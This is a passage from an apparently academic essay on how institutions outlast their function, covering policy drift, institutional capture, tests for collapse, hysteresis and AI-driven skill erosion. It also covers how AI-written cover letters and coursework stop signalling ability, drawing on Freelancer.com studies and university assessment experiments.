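Gray (2026) has since revised the scheme in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, which compares an organisation's meetings and output with its own past to classify its state as life, stagnation, change or decline. She warns that none of these labels shows whether an organisation works well, and that stagnation can be useful. The United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. When the money ran out in the 1950s, the organisation lost its central purpose, but its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD. An observer in 1958 could have correctly said that it was no longer doing what it was for, but closing it would probably still have been a mistake.

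### Rules that stand still

In all these examples, somebody has stopped doing the job or never started. But an institution can also lose its effect while everyone in it does their job. Suppose a country insures employees against unemployment, and over thirty years half its workforce becomes self-employed. The insurance office still pays every valid claim on time under the same law, but many people who lose their work now get nothing.

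*Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) describes "drift", in which a policy's effects change although the policy itself stays much the same. Hacker argues that American social programmes came to cover a shrinking share of the risks people faced, although most of the programmes survived. Other researchers had found few large cuts to these programmes since the 1970s and concluded that the welfare state was stable. In 1995, more than a third of American social spending, after allowing for taxes, went through private benefits that the government subsidised and regulated, such as employer health insurance. Lower-paid workers were rapidly losing that cover, and no law had to change for this to happen.

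Drift is sometimes accidental, but Hacker thinks it is often deliberate, because politicians who dare not abolish a popular programme can still block updates to it. In the early 1990s, reformers tried to extend health cover as private insurance shrank, and their opponents defeated them. A study that counts only changes in the law would record no change. In *Layering and Drift*, Farrell (2005) discusses a later chapter by Hacker in *Beyond Continuity*, a book on gradual institutional change edited by Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen. Farrell notes that abolishing a large programme is extremely difficult in American politics because proposals can be blocked at so many points. The same obstacles presumably make a programme hard to improve.

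Whether drift amounts to a loss of function depends on how one describes the function, as it did with the regrown forest. The insurance office has lost a good deal if it exists to protect people who lose their work, but nothing if it exists to pay the claims that the law allows. Hacker leans towards seeing its function as protection, though he also says we should not assume that a welfare state ought to adjust to every new risk.

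### Institutions that work for someone else

A captured institution can look much like an empty one from outside, but it still gets results for whoever captured it. For example, a licensing office might reliably give permits to the minister's friends and find fault with everyone else's paperwork. It has competent staff and a clear purpose, and the minister would notice at once if it stopped working.

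Low-quality election observers, which researchers call "zombie monitors", are a real example. In *Zombies Ahead*, Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) report that their number keeps growing, and argue that a country is more likely to host them if it has ties to autocratic powers that promote them. An observer who approves a rigged election doesn't help the voters, but may be very useful to the government that rigged it. Gray's zombies, by contrast, don't seem to benefit anyone much.

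Capture often involves what political scientists call conversion, which *Three routes to pension reform* (2010) describes as using old arrangements in new ways. But conversion can also be open and harmless, as when the organization created for the Marshall Plan became the OECD.

The distinction between empty and captured institutions is not always clear. An absent teacher still draws a salary, so an empty school serves somebody. Pritchett and colleagues note that once an organisation mainly collects money for insiders, the political system often adapts, and few influential people still want reform. A reasonable test is whether the institution uses its special powers to benefit particular people. The minister's licensing office does this when it grants permits, whereas the school merely pays people who do not teach. The remedies also differ, because more money and training might help an empty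 office but would make a captured one better at serving the wrong people.

### Some of them never worked

Calling any of this a loss requires evidence that the function once existed, and much of the evidence doesn't go back far enough. Gray counts every organisation as alive in the year of its founding, so every zombie in her data has lost something by definition. Pritchett and colleagues assume the opposite and start every state at the bottom of the scale. Neither starting point was observed. Gray argues that governments would hardly rent a building and hire staff for an organisation they expected to fail. That is plausible, but their good intentions don't show that a trade bloc worked in its first year.

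Isomorphic mimicry mostly describes institutions that never performed their function. The courthouse in the Solomon Islands had barely begun to hear cases, so it isn't an example of lost function. The two Indian surveys show that the schools were failing in 1996 and twelve years later, but not that the teachers had ever been there. Decoupling can describe institutions that lost their function or never had it. Meyer and Rowan's remark about American schools describes a change over time, but most of their examples could be organisations that had been decoupled since they opened.

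Drift is the clearest account of loss, because the law and the old records show whom a programme used to protect. Gray's organisations are a mixture, but one of them shows how a loss can happen. The Caribbean Community put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous, partly to honour its prime minister. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, and Georgetown became dangerous. Consultants reported in 2012 that the headquarters had once attracted the best candidates but now struggled to fill its senior posts, and that many of the people at the top were past retirement age. As in the mountain ash forest, too few replacements were coming up in time. The Community still regularly produces meetings and plans, but its members often fail to carry the plans out.

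This research gives stronger evidence that institutions can last without performing their function than that working institutions lose it. Anyone who claims that AI has destroyed the function of a court or a university will need records of what the institution did before. Without them, critics can fairly reply that it never worked well.

### What keeps an empty institution going

An institution that has lost its function survives because it keeps receiving money and recognition without anyone checking its results. Trustees look at credentials, donors count training sessions, and member states note that the annual meeting took place. They are judging the institution's form, which is easy to check, while checking its function is difficult and sometimes embarrassing.

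Drift fits this less neatly. A programme that covers fewer and fewer people still helps those it covers, and they will defend it. The people it misses may not know it was supposed to help them. But its funding depends just as little on whether it serves its wider purpose, because the money comes from the law and the support of current beneficiaries.

Some institutions that lose their function do eventually close. *Death of international organizations* found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. According to Gray, these organisations often failed to meet their ambitions and then ran out of money, as members stopped paying their dues and sent less important people to meetings. She leaves open why others in a similar condition survive, but suggests that staff want to keep their jobs, governments enjoy the prestige, or dissolving an organisation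 is more trouble than paying for it.

One remedy is to pay for results. Under Cash on Delivery, a donor and a government agree on a target, such as the number of children who finish school, and the donor pays only after a third party confirms the progress. Pritchett and colleagues liked the idea but were not sure that donors would take the risk. Officials may also learn to hit the target without doing the job. And such schemes need a result that an outsider can measure, but if Meyer and Rowan are right, institutions lose their function most easily where nobody can measure the result.

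## Telling collapse from decline, reform and replacement

Suppose a small-claims court has changed a lot in ten years. If it still settles disputes over unpaid bills, but takes four times as long and makes more mistakes, it has declined. If it now hears disputes by video and settles them as well as before, it has reformed. If people instead take their disputes to an ombudsman who settles them just as fairly, the ombudsman has replaced the court. If the court still stamps claims but nobody settles the disputes, there or anywhere else, it has collapsed.

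Real cases are seldom this clear. *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse* (Cumming and Peterson, 2017) proposes four tests for separating collapse from other kinds of change. Cumming and Peterson had in mind systems made up of people and the environment they live off, such as a fishery or an ancient farming kingdom, but most of their reasoning doesn't depend on the environmental part.

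### Four tests

On their account, a system has collapsed only if it meets all four conditions:

1. It has lost its identity, because key actors, parts and interactions have disappeared.
2. The loss was fast compared with the time the system takes to renew itself. Where people are involved, that usually means less than a human generation, or about 25 years. For redwoods it might mean a century.
3. The system lost a substantial amount of "capital", which can be social, financial, natural or built.
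4. The loss lasted longer than a generation, or much longer than the system's usual ups and downs.

To show what "substantial" might mean, Cumming and Peterson collected figures from events that people had already called collapses. The spawning stock of Newfoundland cod fell by 99 per cent, the Lowland Maya population by over 90 per cent, and the number of Akkadian settlements in Mesopotamia by 40 per cent. In the crash of 2008, imports and exports fell by more than 10 per cent in most rich countries. A range from 10 to 99 per cent gives little guidance, and the method is slightly circular because it assumes that these events were collapses.

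Another of their examples bases the threshold on a mechanism. If a landscape loses trees at random, the remaining forest becomes more disconnected than connected once it covers less than 45 per cent of the land, and animals that depend on forest begin to suffer. This gives a reason to draw the line at 45 per cent, but a comparable reason is harder to find for a court.

Cumming and Peterson also reviewed 17 cases: nine of ancient and medieval societies, six of ecosystems and two of economies. They count 14 mechanisms of collapse, though their table lists 13, and group them into five families by how the system is organised. Hierarchies tend to become top-heavy. On one account, this happened to Rome as each new layer of administration cost more and achieved less. In networks, trouble spreads from one member to another, as it did among banks in 2008. Other systems fail because their rules and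 problems are on different scales, because an outside force destroys them or wears them down, or because their boundaries leak. Cumming and Peterson offer all this as hypotheses. They chose the cases for variety, so the list can't show which kinds of collapse are common.

Experts often disagree about whether anything collapsed in these cases. The Norse settlers of Greenland may have starved or gradually moved away. Some researchers blame drought and deforestation for the end of Chaco Canyon, a Pueblo centre in the American Southwest, but one argues that beliefs changed and people no longer needed its religious sites. In Bronze Age Ireland, a wealthy elite controlled the long trade routes that bronze required. Iron, which was easier to get, replaced bronze and made those routes redundant, but the upheaval may still have been a disaster for many of the people who lived through it.

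### Which tests suit institutions

For institutions, the identity test needs to count the loss of a single relationship as collapse, provided the institution's identity depends on that relationship. When a judge signs rulings without reading them, the judge, the software and the parties are all still present, and the only interaction lost is the judge's reading of the case. Cumming and Peterson also hold that an assessor can demonstrate collapse without defining a system by its function. That may work for a forest, where someone can count the trees, but when an institution has kept all its staff and procedures, its function is the main thing left to examine.

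They accept that identity is subjective, because it depends on what interests the observer, but deny that it is arbitrary. The law treats people as different persons once they come of age, while their friends notice no change. Both views are reasonable as long as everyone knows which criteria are in use.

The speed test is harder to defend, although it fits Newton's point about what the word means, and pace matters to those affected. If a profession's skills fade over sixty years, people have time to learn other skills and build alternatives. Almost every institution also changes beyond recognition over long periods. Medieval universities taught in Latin and excluded women, but few people would say that universities have collapsed since then.

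But Cumming and Peterson don't keep to the test. Their cases include Merrymeeting Bay in New England, which overfishing, dams and pollution degraded over two centuries. Their figures for substantial loss include Detroit, whose population took about sixty years to fall by 60 per cent. One of their mechanisms of collapse is "grinding down", the gradual depletion of something a system needs, and they say that some mechanisms produce slow collapses.

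A speed test would also exclude the losses that people are most likely to miss. Clerks would notice and talk about it if every judge stopped reading cases overnight, but nobody would have much to report if each generation of judges read a little less than the last. Policy drift would often fail the test too, since it can take decades. It seems better to record speed than to require it, since speed affects what anyone can do about the loss.

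The capital test works only if assessors count the right capital. The schools in rural India gained pupils and buildings while their teachers stayed away. The capital an institution can't do without is usually harder to count, and includes people who know how to do the work, reliable records, and the trust of the people it serves. An institution that has stopped working but kept these could start again fairly soon, so applying this test is largely the same as judging whether the loss will last.

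Waiting a generation to see whether a loss lasts is not practical for AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so no loss it caused could have lasted that long before the late 2040s. An assessor today has to ask instead whether the institution still has the means to recover.

### Choosing what to compare with

A critic can make any court look collapsed by comparing it with an imaginary one where every judge reads every page. The opposite mistake is to forget how much has already been lost. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome" in his field, in which each generation of scientists takes as normal the fish stocks they found at the start of their careers and measures later losses from there. Because each generation starts from smaller stocks, a fish population can dwindle to almost nothing while nobody records more than a modest decline. A lawyer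 whose first employer already drafts everything with AI could easily make the same mistake about legal work.

Keith and colleagues guard against this by measuring historical declines from a notional date of 1750, roughly when industrialisation began. Industrialisation began at different times in different countries, but a common date makes the results comparable. No single year would suit every institution, and studies of AI's effects probably need two dates. A date just before the institution adopted AI helps to show what has changed since, though not that AI was the cause. A much earlier date shows whether the function was already disappearing. For example, if judges were already signing their clerks' drafts unread in 2015, software that writes better drafts may have improved the rulings without reducing the judges' scrutiny of them.

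### When something else takes over

Email now does most of what personal letters used to do. A postal service that carries few letters has lost one of its functions, but people can still send each other messages, faster and more cheaply, so nobody needs to revive letter writing.

In ecology, Keith and colleagues count an ecosystem's replacement by a different one as collapse, because their aim is to protect species. But people more often want a result from an institution, and another system may be able to supply it. The replacement has to supply that result to the same people. Email doesn't help someone who relied on the post and has no internet access, and a national average would hide that person's loss. If the function includes a relation between people, as some lawyers think judging does, a substitute that produces the same rulings performs only part of it.

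Sometimes the successor does a different job and people come to value it. Before anyone settled in New Zealand, forest covered nearly all the land below the treeline. Polynesian settlers burned large areas of it, and European settlers later brought sheep and more fires. Much of the dry east of the South Island became tussock grassland, which New Zealanders now prize and try to conserve. *Novel ecosystems* (Hobbs, Arico and colleagues, 2006) uses this grassland as an example of a new combination of species that people created but that can persist without people. Hobbs and colleagues argue that returning such places to an earlier state is often impossible or too expensive, so managers should consider what benefits they now provide. One reviewer of their draft called the examples ecological disasters and thought it would be hard to make anything good of them.

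Norway's coastal heathland, which Keith and colleagues describe, shows how much the baseline matters. Farmers created it by clearing forest, then burned and grazed it for several thousand years. Norwegian assessors rate it Endangered because this farming has declined and the trees are coming back. The return of the trees might count as a recovery if the baseline were a date before the farmers arrived.

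James Aronson, who co-wrote the paper on novel ecosystems, also co-wrote a critique of the concept eight years later. In *A critique of the 'novel ecosystem' concept*, Murcia, Aronson and colleagues (2014) objected that nobody had shown these ecosystems to be past the point of no return, or said how much change makes an ecosystem novel. In one review of 89 restoration projects, restored sites had on average 80 to 86 per cent of the biodiversity and services of comparable undamaged sites. In another review, 621 restored or newly created wetlands reached an average of about 75 per cent within 50 to 100 years. These averages probably overstate how well other places would recover, since people tend to restore sites where they expect to succeed. Murcia and colleagues also feared that the label would give companies a "license to trash", because they could avoid paying for restoration by calling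 the damaged land novel.

An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers could excuse the loss by calling what remains a new model of service. But some successors are good. A university that gave up teaching might become an excellent research institute, and closing it would be a waste. Its would-be students would still need teachers, however, so an assessor should judge the loss of the old function separately from the value of the new one.

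### Why removing the cause may not be enough

Some systems break down at one level of pressure and recover only at a much lower one, which scientists call hysteresis. Shallow lakes are the standard example. Water plants help keep a lake clear, partly by sheltering the tiny animals that eat algae. Fertiliser feeds the algae, and past a certain point they make the water too murky for the plants to survive. Once the plants have died, the lake can stay murky even if farmers cut their fertiliser use to a level at which the water used to be clear.

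Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, give a minimal model:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + r\,\frac{x^p}{x^p + h^p}$$

Here $x$ is the amount of nutrients held in floating algae, which makes the water murky. Nutrients enter the lake at rate $a$, and $b$ sets how quickly they leave. The last term is the rate at which the lake recycles nutrients internally. It rises towards $r$ once $x$ passes $h$, and a larger $p$ makes the rise steeper. Without recycling, the lake always settles at $x = a/b$, so it recovers along the same path by which it declined. If recycling rises steeply enough, the lake can have two stable states. For example, when $b$, $r$ and $h$ are all 1 and $p$ is 8, a clear lake turns murky when $a$ rises past about 0.66, but a murky one clears only when $a$ falls below about 0.39. Between those values, the lake can be clear or murky, depending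 on its history.

Kuiper, van Altena and colleagues (2015), in *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, found a wider gap in a detailed model based on data from more than 40 lakes. The simulated lake turned murky when phosphorus input rose to 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day and cleared only when it fell to 1.3. Chlorophyll, a common indicator of water quality, hardly changed before the switch, so a manager who relied on it would have had no warning.

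The evidence for hysteresis in real lakes is mixed. Scheffer and colleagues have field data from Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, where plants returned only at much lower phosphorus levels than those at which they had vanished. But Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, did not find two separate states in data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. In the 99 lakes with enough data to average over five years, nutrients explained over 80 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll. This doubt about hysteresis even in shallow lakes is a reason not to assume it in a court.

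People's reliance on AI is still a reason to suspect it, because skills fade without practice and less skilled people need the tool more. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a group of workers who tend to copy more successful colleagues. Unaided work is worth the worker's skill, which lies between 0 and 1, grows with practice and fades when the worker uses AI. Work done with AI is worth a fixed amount $b$. A group of experts takes up AI only if $b$ is above 1, meaning that AI beats expert work. Once everyone relies on AI, though, a worker who gives it up starts with almost no skill and may well go back to it before becoming good enough for anyone to copy. In Lambiotte's main example, the group returns to unaided work only if $b$ falls below about 0.32.

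Suppose low prices push $b$ above 1 for a few years, and then prices rise and $b$ drops to 0.6. The group keeps using AI, although its members would produce work worth 1 with their old skills. If $b$ had stayed above 1, they would have lost a skill they no longer needed, which is replacement. At 0.6, they are worse off than before and stuck. The point of return depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget. Doubling the speed of relearning raises it from 0.32 to 0.49.

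This is a theoretical model, and its workers never plan ahead. A hospital could foresee the problem and order its doctors to practise. Another model, in the 2026 paper *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression*, supports that kind of remedy. In it, removing AI does not help a group whose abilities have fallen too far, but apprenticeships and retraining can restore those abilities. Ecologists have similarly cleared some murky lakes by temporarily removing most of the fish.

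*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, is more optimistic about people who once had a skill. It says resuming practice should in principle restore the skill, and assessments should reveal the decline. That presumably works best while somebody still remembers how to do the job. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), recovery takes about 2.8 times as long when an institution has lost nearly all of its ability as when individuals keep some of theirs (about 78 arbitrary units of time, compared with 28).

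### Why collapse is rarely reversed

Keith and colleagues give five reasons why collapsed ecosystems seldom recover in practice. Each has a plausible counterpart in institutions.

| Why ecosystems seldom recover | What might happen in an institution |
|---|---|
| Parts of the old system no longer exist | The people who could train successors have retired or died |
| The original cause is still at work | The budget still has no room for the staff whom software replaced |
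| Barriers or long delays prevent recovery | Staff have rebuilt their routines around AI, and new experts take years to train |
| Restoration is impossible or too expensive | Old records mix human judgments with AI output, and nobody can separate them |
| Recovery needs constant effort, which people rarely keep up | A retraining programme loses its funding when public interest fades |

The missing trainers may be the most serious of these. The Aral salmon is apparently extinct, so nobody can fully restore the old Aral Sea, even if the water returns. A profession that has lost its last competent members can sometimes recover, because people can relearn the craft from books or from colleagues abroad, but recovery would be slow.

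There is little evidence from real institutions. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that altered routines, tainted data, lost skills and distrust can outlast an AI system after its owner switches it off. One of its two examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it marked down women. Frimpong admits that nobody has documented whether the tool had a lasting effect on how Amazon's recruiters work.

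The other, better documented example is the Dutch tax authority, which from 2013 to 2019 used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed that fewer than half the recognised victims had received compensation. The harm outlasted the algorithm, but this doesn't establish that the authority had lost the ability to assess claims properly, which a claim of collapse would require.

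### A procedure for claimed cases

Anyone who claims that an institution has collapsed, because of AI or anything else, can check the claim in six steps.

1. Write down which system is in question and what it must do to count as that kind of system. If people disagree about this, go through the remaining steps separately for each description.
2. Find dated evidence that the system used to do it. Without that, it may never have worked, and nobody can yet say that it collapsed.
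3. Check whether it still does it, by looking at results and not at staff numbers or output. If it does the job as well as before by new methods, it has reformed. If it does the job worse or for fewer people, it has declined.
4. If it has stopped, ask whether anyone still needs the job done. The March of Dimes moved on from polio when the disease was nearly beaten, and that was not a collapse.
5. If people do need it, find out whether another system now does the job for the same people and about as well. If so, that system has replaced the old one. If it serves only some of them, the rest have still suffered a loss, and the last step applies to them.
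6. If nobody does the job, work out what starting again would take. An institution that still has the necessary people, records and trust is in severe decline but could recover. If it has lost them and has no realistic way to rebuild them, it has collapsed, even if this took fifty years and the offices are still open.

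## Job applications and coursework when AI can write them

A cover letter can help an employer even if it adds no facts to the applicant's CV. Writing a good one takes time and some understanding of the job, and people who would be bad at the job are less likely to bother. Economists call such an action a signal, because it conveys information by being harder for some people than for others. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) applied the idea to education. In its model, employers can't see who is able, but able people find it easier to get through a degree, so it can make sense to pay graduates more even if the degree taught them nothing useful.

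If AI makes job applications and coursework easy for everyone to write, people can keep submitting them after they stop providing information about the people who submit them. This is probably the simplest way for a procedure to outlast its function, since nobody has to neglect their work or lie about it.

### How a letter stops being informative

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them would be good at it. A tailored letter costs a strong applicant 1, in some unit of time and trouble, and a weak applicant 4, because the weak applicant has to find out what the job involves. Being taken for a strong applicant is worth 3. A strong applicant who writes a letter therefore comes out 2 ahead, and a weak one would end up 1 behind. Only the strong applicants write, and the employer can trust all 20 letters. In general, if $v$ is what a letter is worth to someone whom the employer then takes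 to be strong, letters separate the two groups when

$$c_{\text{strong}} < v < c_{\text{weak}}.$$

Now suppose AI cuts both costs to 0.1. All 100 applicants write a letter, so the chance that any given letter comes from a strong applicant is 20 per cent, which the employer already knew before reading any of them.

Applicants still have a reason to send letters if the employer takes a missing letter as a bad sign and treats everyone else as having a 20 per cent chance of being strong. Sending a letter then brings an applicant about 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, less 0.1 for producing it, so every applicant does better by sending one. Strong applicants' net gain falls from 2 to 0.5, while weak applicants' rises from 0 to 0.5. The employer has five times as many letters to read and learns nothing from them about who is strong.

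Some readers stop accepting submissions altogether. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) cites a science-fiction magazine that closed to submissions in February 2023 after a flood of AI-generated stories. The closure made that failure easy to see, but there is no such sign when an employer skims applicants' letters and picks someone anyway.

Cheapness alone doesn't do the damage. If AI had cut the cost to 0.1 for strong applicants but only to 3.5 for weak ones, letters would work as well as before and waste less of everyone's time. So a lot depends on whom AI helps more, which Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, put at the centre of their model. They write the quality of a pitch as

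$$s = a + e + g + \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is effort, $e$ is expertise, $g$ is the boost that the writer gets from AI and $\varepsilon$ is luck. The employer sees only $s$ and wants to know $e$. The average squared error of the employer's best guess is $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_e^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between expertise and pitch quality. When applicants can use AI,

$$\rho^2 = \frac{(\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_{eg})^2}{\sigma_e^2\,(\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_g^2 + 2\sigma_{eg} + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)}.$$

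The important term is $\sigma_{eg}$, the covariance between expertise and the AI boost, which is positive if AI helps experts more. Let expertise and luck each have a variance of 1, and the AI boost a variance of 2. Without AI, the employer's error is 0.5. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, the error rises to 0.75. If the covariance is 1, the error falls to 0.33, so AI can make a signal better.

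Cowgill and colleagues tested which happens in practice by recruiting 343 people online in 2023 to write pitches for jobs or for start-up funding. Each person wrote about a field they knew and a field they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people, with experience of hiring or investing, guessed which writers were experts. ChatGPT increased these evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 per cent. But it improved their accuracy for writers from non-English-speaking countries, apparently because those writers needed to know the field to get much out of ChatGPT.

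An increase of 4 to 9 per cent is far from the total loss in the worked example. The researchers also told the evaluators which pitches involved ChatGPT, an advantage that employers lack.

### What happened on Freelancer.com

The best evidence from a real market comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers around the world apply with a price and a short proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT near the middle of that period, and in April 2023 the website added its own tool that writes a proposal in one click. Employers can't see which applicants used the tool.

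Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal got no credit for tailoring if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. Click records also let them estimate how long each worker spent reading the post and writing the proposal.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
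|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| What a better proposal was worth | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | None |

The "after" figures come from March to July 2024, except for the number of applications, which covers the whole period from ChatGPT's release. "What a better proposal was worth" is the price cut that would improve a worker's chances as much as a proposal one standard deviation better would.

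Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers apparently used the proposal to judge how much care a worker would take. But among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took longer had slightly lower scores.

The value employers placed on a better proposal fell by 42 per cent but did not disappear. By 2024, though, a high proposal score no longer predicted good work, at least among the 1,659 hired workers in that part of the data. If that is right, some employers were still paying extra for a quality that no longer helped them pick good workers. Meanwhile, the site had more than twice as many applications per job, and they were better written.

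### Whether employers hired worse people

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT and then removed the proposals, leaving employers with only the price and the worker's profile. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less often when price mattered more. Their profiles didn't help much, because characteristics such as reputation and country explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

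These figures come from a model, not from counts of real hires. The model estimates ability from how workers bid and how much effort they make, and it assumes that proposals have become useless and that employers find nothing to replace them.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied how employers on the same website responded to 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs from January to September 2023, before and after the writing tool arrived. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 per cent. It weakened by 36 per cent even for letters written without the tool, so people who did their own writing got less credit for it. Employers turned instead to workers' records on the site, and the link between reputation and getting a reply grew 22 per cent stronger. Cui and colleagues found no visible change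 in how many jobs employers filled, how many of those the workers completed, or what the jobs paid.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Even in the simulation, the hiring rate hardly falls, and employers come out slightly ahead because they get weaker workers at lower prices. The simulation's large effect is on which workers get the jobs, and Cui and colleagues had no measure of ability that would have shown this. The studies do disagree about pay, which fell by 5 per cent in the simulation but held steady in reality. Completion rates also held steady, which is some evidence that the people hired were good enough, though AI may have helped weaker programmers finish jobs they would once have failed.

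On this evidence, cover letters lost much of their function within months, but the market as a whole did not. Work histories partly replaced letters, but they do not help people applying for a first job, who sent 21 per cent of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's later data, up from 13 per cent. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes a model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which firms respond to uninformative letters by relying on experience, and so reject newcomers who would have done well. Hiring figures could stay normal for years while the market became steadily harder to enter.

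### Were letters ever much good?

Even before ChatGPT, the average worker on Freelancer.com spent under a minute and a half on an application, but a good letter still gave employers useful information for choosing between strangers. It improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 price cut on a typical bid of about $150. By Cui and colleagues' measure, tailoring explained less than 0.03 per cent of the variation in who got a reply, which could suggest that letters never mattered much, but that number is so low partly because nearly all applications fail, whatever the letter is like.

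Polished writing can also help employers see an applicant's real qualities. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) describes a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers. Software that corrected people's writing without composing it raised hiring by 8 per cent and wages by 10 per cent. Employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired, so bad grammar had presumably led them to overlook some good workers.

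Software that writes the whole letter seems to have a different effect. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 Dutch university students write letters to large companies, and randomly allowed some to use ChatGPT. ChatGPT improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the writers. The recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job, and ChatGPT improved neither. The students had the free version from spring 2024, so this may no longer hold. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at telling which letters were written with AI help.

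*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that AI evaluators prefer letters from particular models, whatever the quality of the candidate. When employers use AI to read applications, a letter can therefore still affect who gets the job, but the deciding difference may be which chatbot the applicant used.

### Interviews and work trials

An employer can replace the letter with something AI can't do for the applicant. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, Galdin recommends live conversations and tests, or short trial contracts in which someone does the first tenth of a job before the employer commits to the rest. These should be better signals than letters ever were, since they depend on the work itself.

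Paid trials and interviews take more money and time than written applications, and more of both comes from the employer instead of the applicant. A typical winning bid in the later Freelancer.com data was $108, so paying someone to do a tenth of the job as a trial costs about $11. Trying out three people costs $32, plus the time it takes to judge their work. Employers seriously considered about 17 applications per job, and talking to each applicant for ten minutes would take nearly three hours. Few people would spend that long hiring for a $108 job, though it is reasonable for a permanent post.

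AI may make interviews cheaper. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the decisions, using the interview and a standardised test. The AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more people still there after thirty days, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse. The last two figures are almost equal, so the additional recruits stayed about as often as the others, and the firm had found suitable people whom its usual interviews would have missed.

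Here, automating a step that many people would have wanted to keep human improved hiring. But the evidence is only a month's retention at one firm, and the advantage could shrink if applicants start using software that feeds them answers during the call.

### Certifying students and teaching them

A university course teaches students and certifies to other people what they can do. Either function can fail while the other still works. Students might learn a great deal on a course that gives everyone the same grade, and a university that taught nothing could still certify its students accurately by setting a fair exam. Coursework has traditionally served both purposes, because writing an essay is good practice and the finished essay is evidence of ability.

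An essay works as evidence in the same way a cover letter does. A student who has understood the subject can write a good essay in a few days, while one who hasn't would first have to catch up on months of work. With AI, both can hand in a good essay the same evening. A degree still requires years of study and high fees, but these are roughly the same for strong and weak students, so they do little to show which students are strong.

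Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues secretly submitted work written entirely by AI to five undergraduate psychology modules at the University of Reading (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). Markers failed to detect 94 per cent of it. On average, it scored above real students' work by about half the distance from one class of degree to the next.

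The test shows that a student could have passed these unsupervised assessments without knowing any psychology. It does not show how many students were doing so, or whether their degrees had become less informative as a result. But today's models write far better than those of 2024, and markers have no obvious new way to detect their work.

The effect on learning depends on how students use AI. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints rather than answers, and some with only their books and notes. Compared with the students who had only books and notes, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. Those with the tutoring version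 did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same in the exam.

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a great success. If coursework counts towards the final grade, AI can raise grades while students learn less, and the university's records will look like evidence of better teaching.

A good AI tutor can also teach better than a good class. In 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard randomly split 194 students into two groups. For one physics lesson, one group used a carefully designed AI tutor while the other attended a lively, well-taught class, and for the next lesson they swapped. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The researchers tested them straight after each lesson, so the result may not hold for a whole term. Most students are also probably using something closer to the ordinary chatbot.

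These students could benefit from the tutor and still have a chatbot write their essays. Their university would then be teaching them better than before, but its grades would be poor evidence of what they had learned.

### Back to the exam hall

Supervised exams are the obvious way to restore a certificate's value as a signal. They make passing much harder again for students who haven't learned the subject than for those who have, and that difference is enough to make the certificate informative. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI and the development of skills, suggests that assessments without AI may restore a signal's value for this reason. Some professional bodies have already acted. According to *AI and the Market for Signals*, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants has held all its scheduled exam sessions in exam centres since March 2026, after several years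 in which many candidates could sit them at home.

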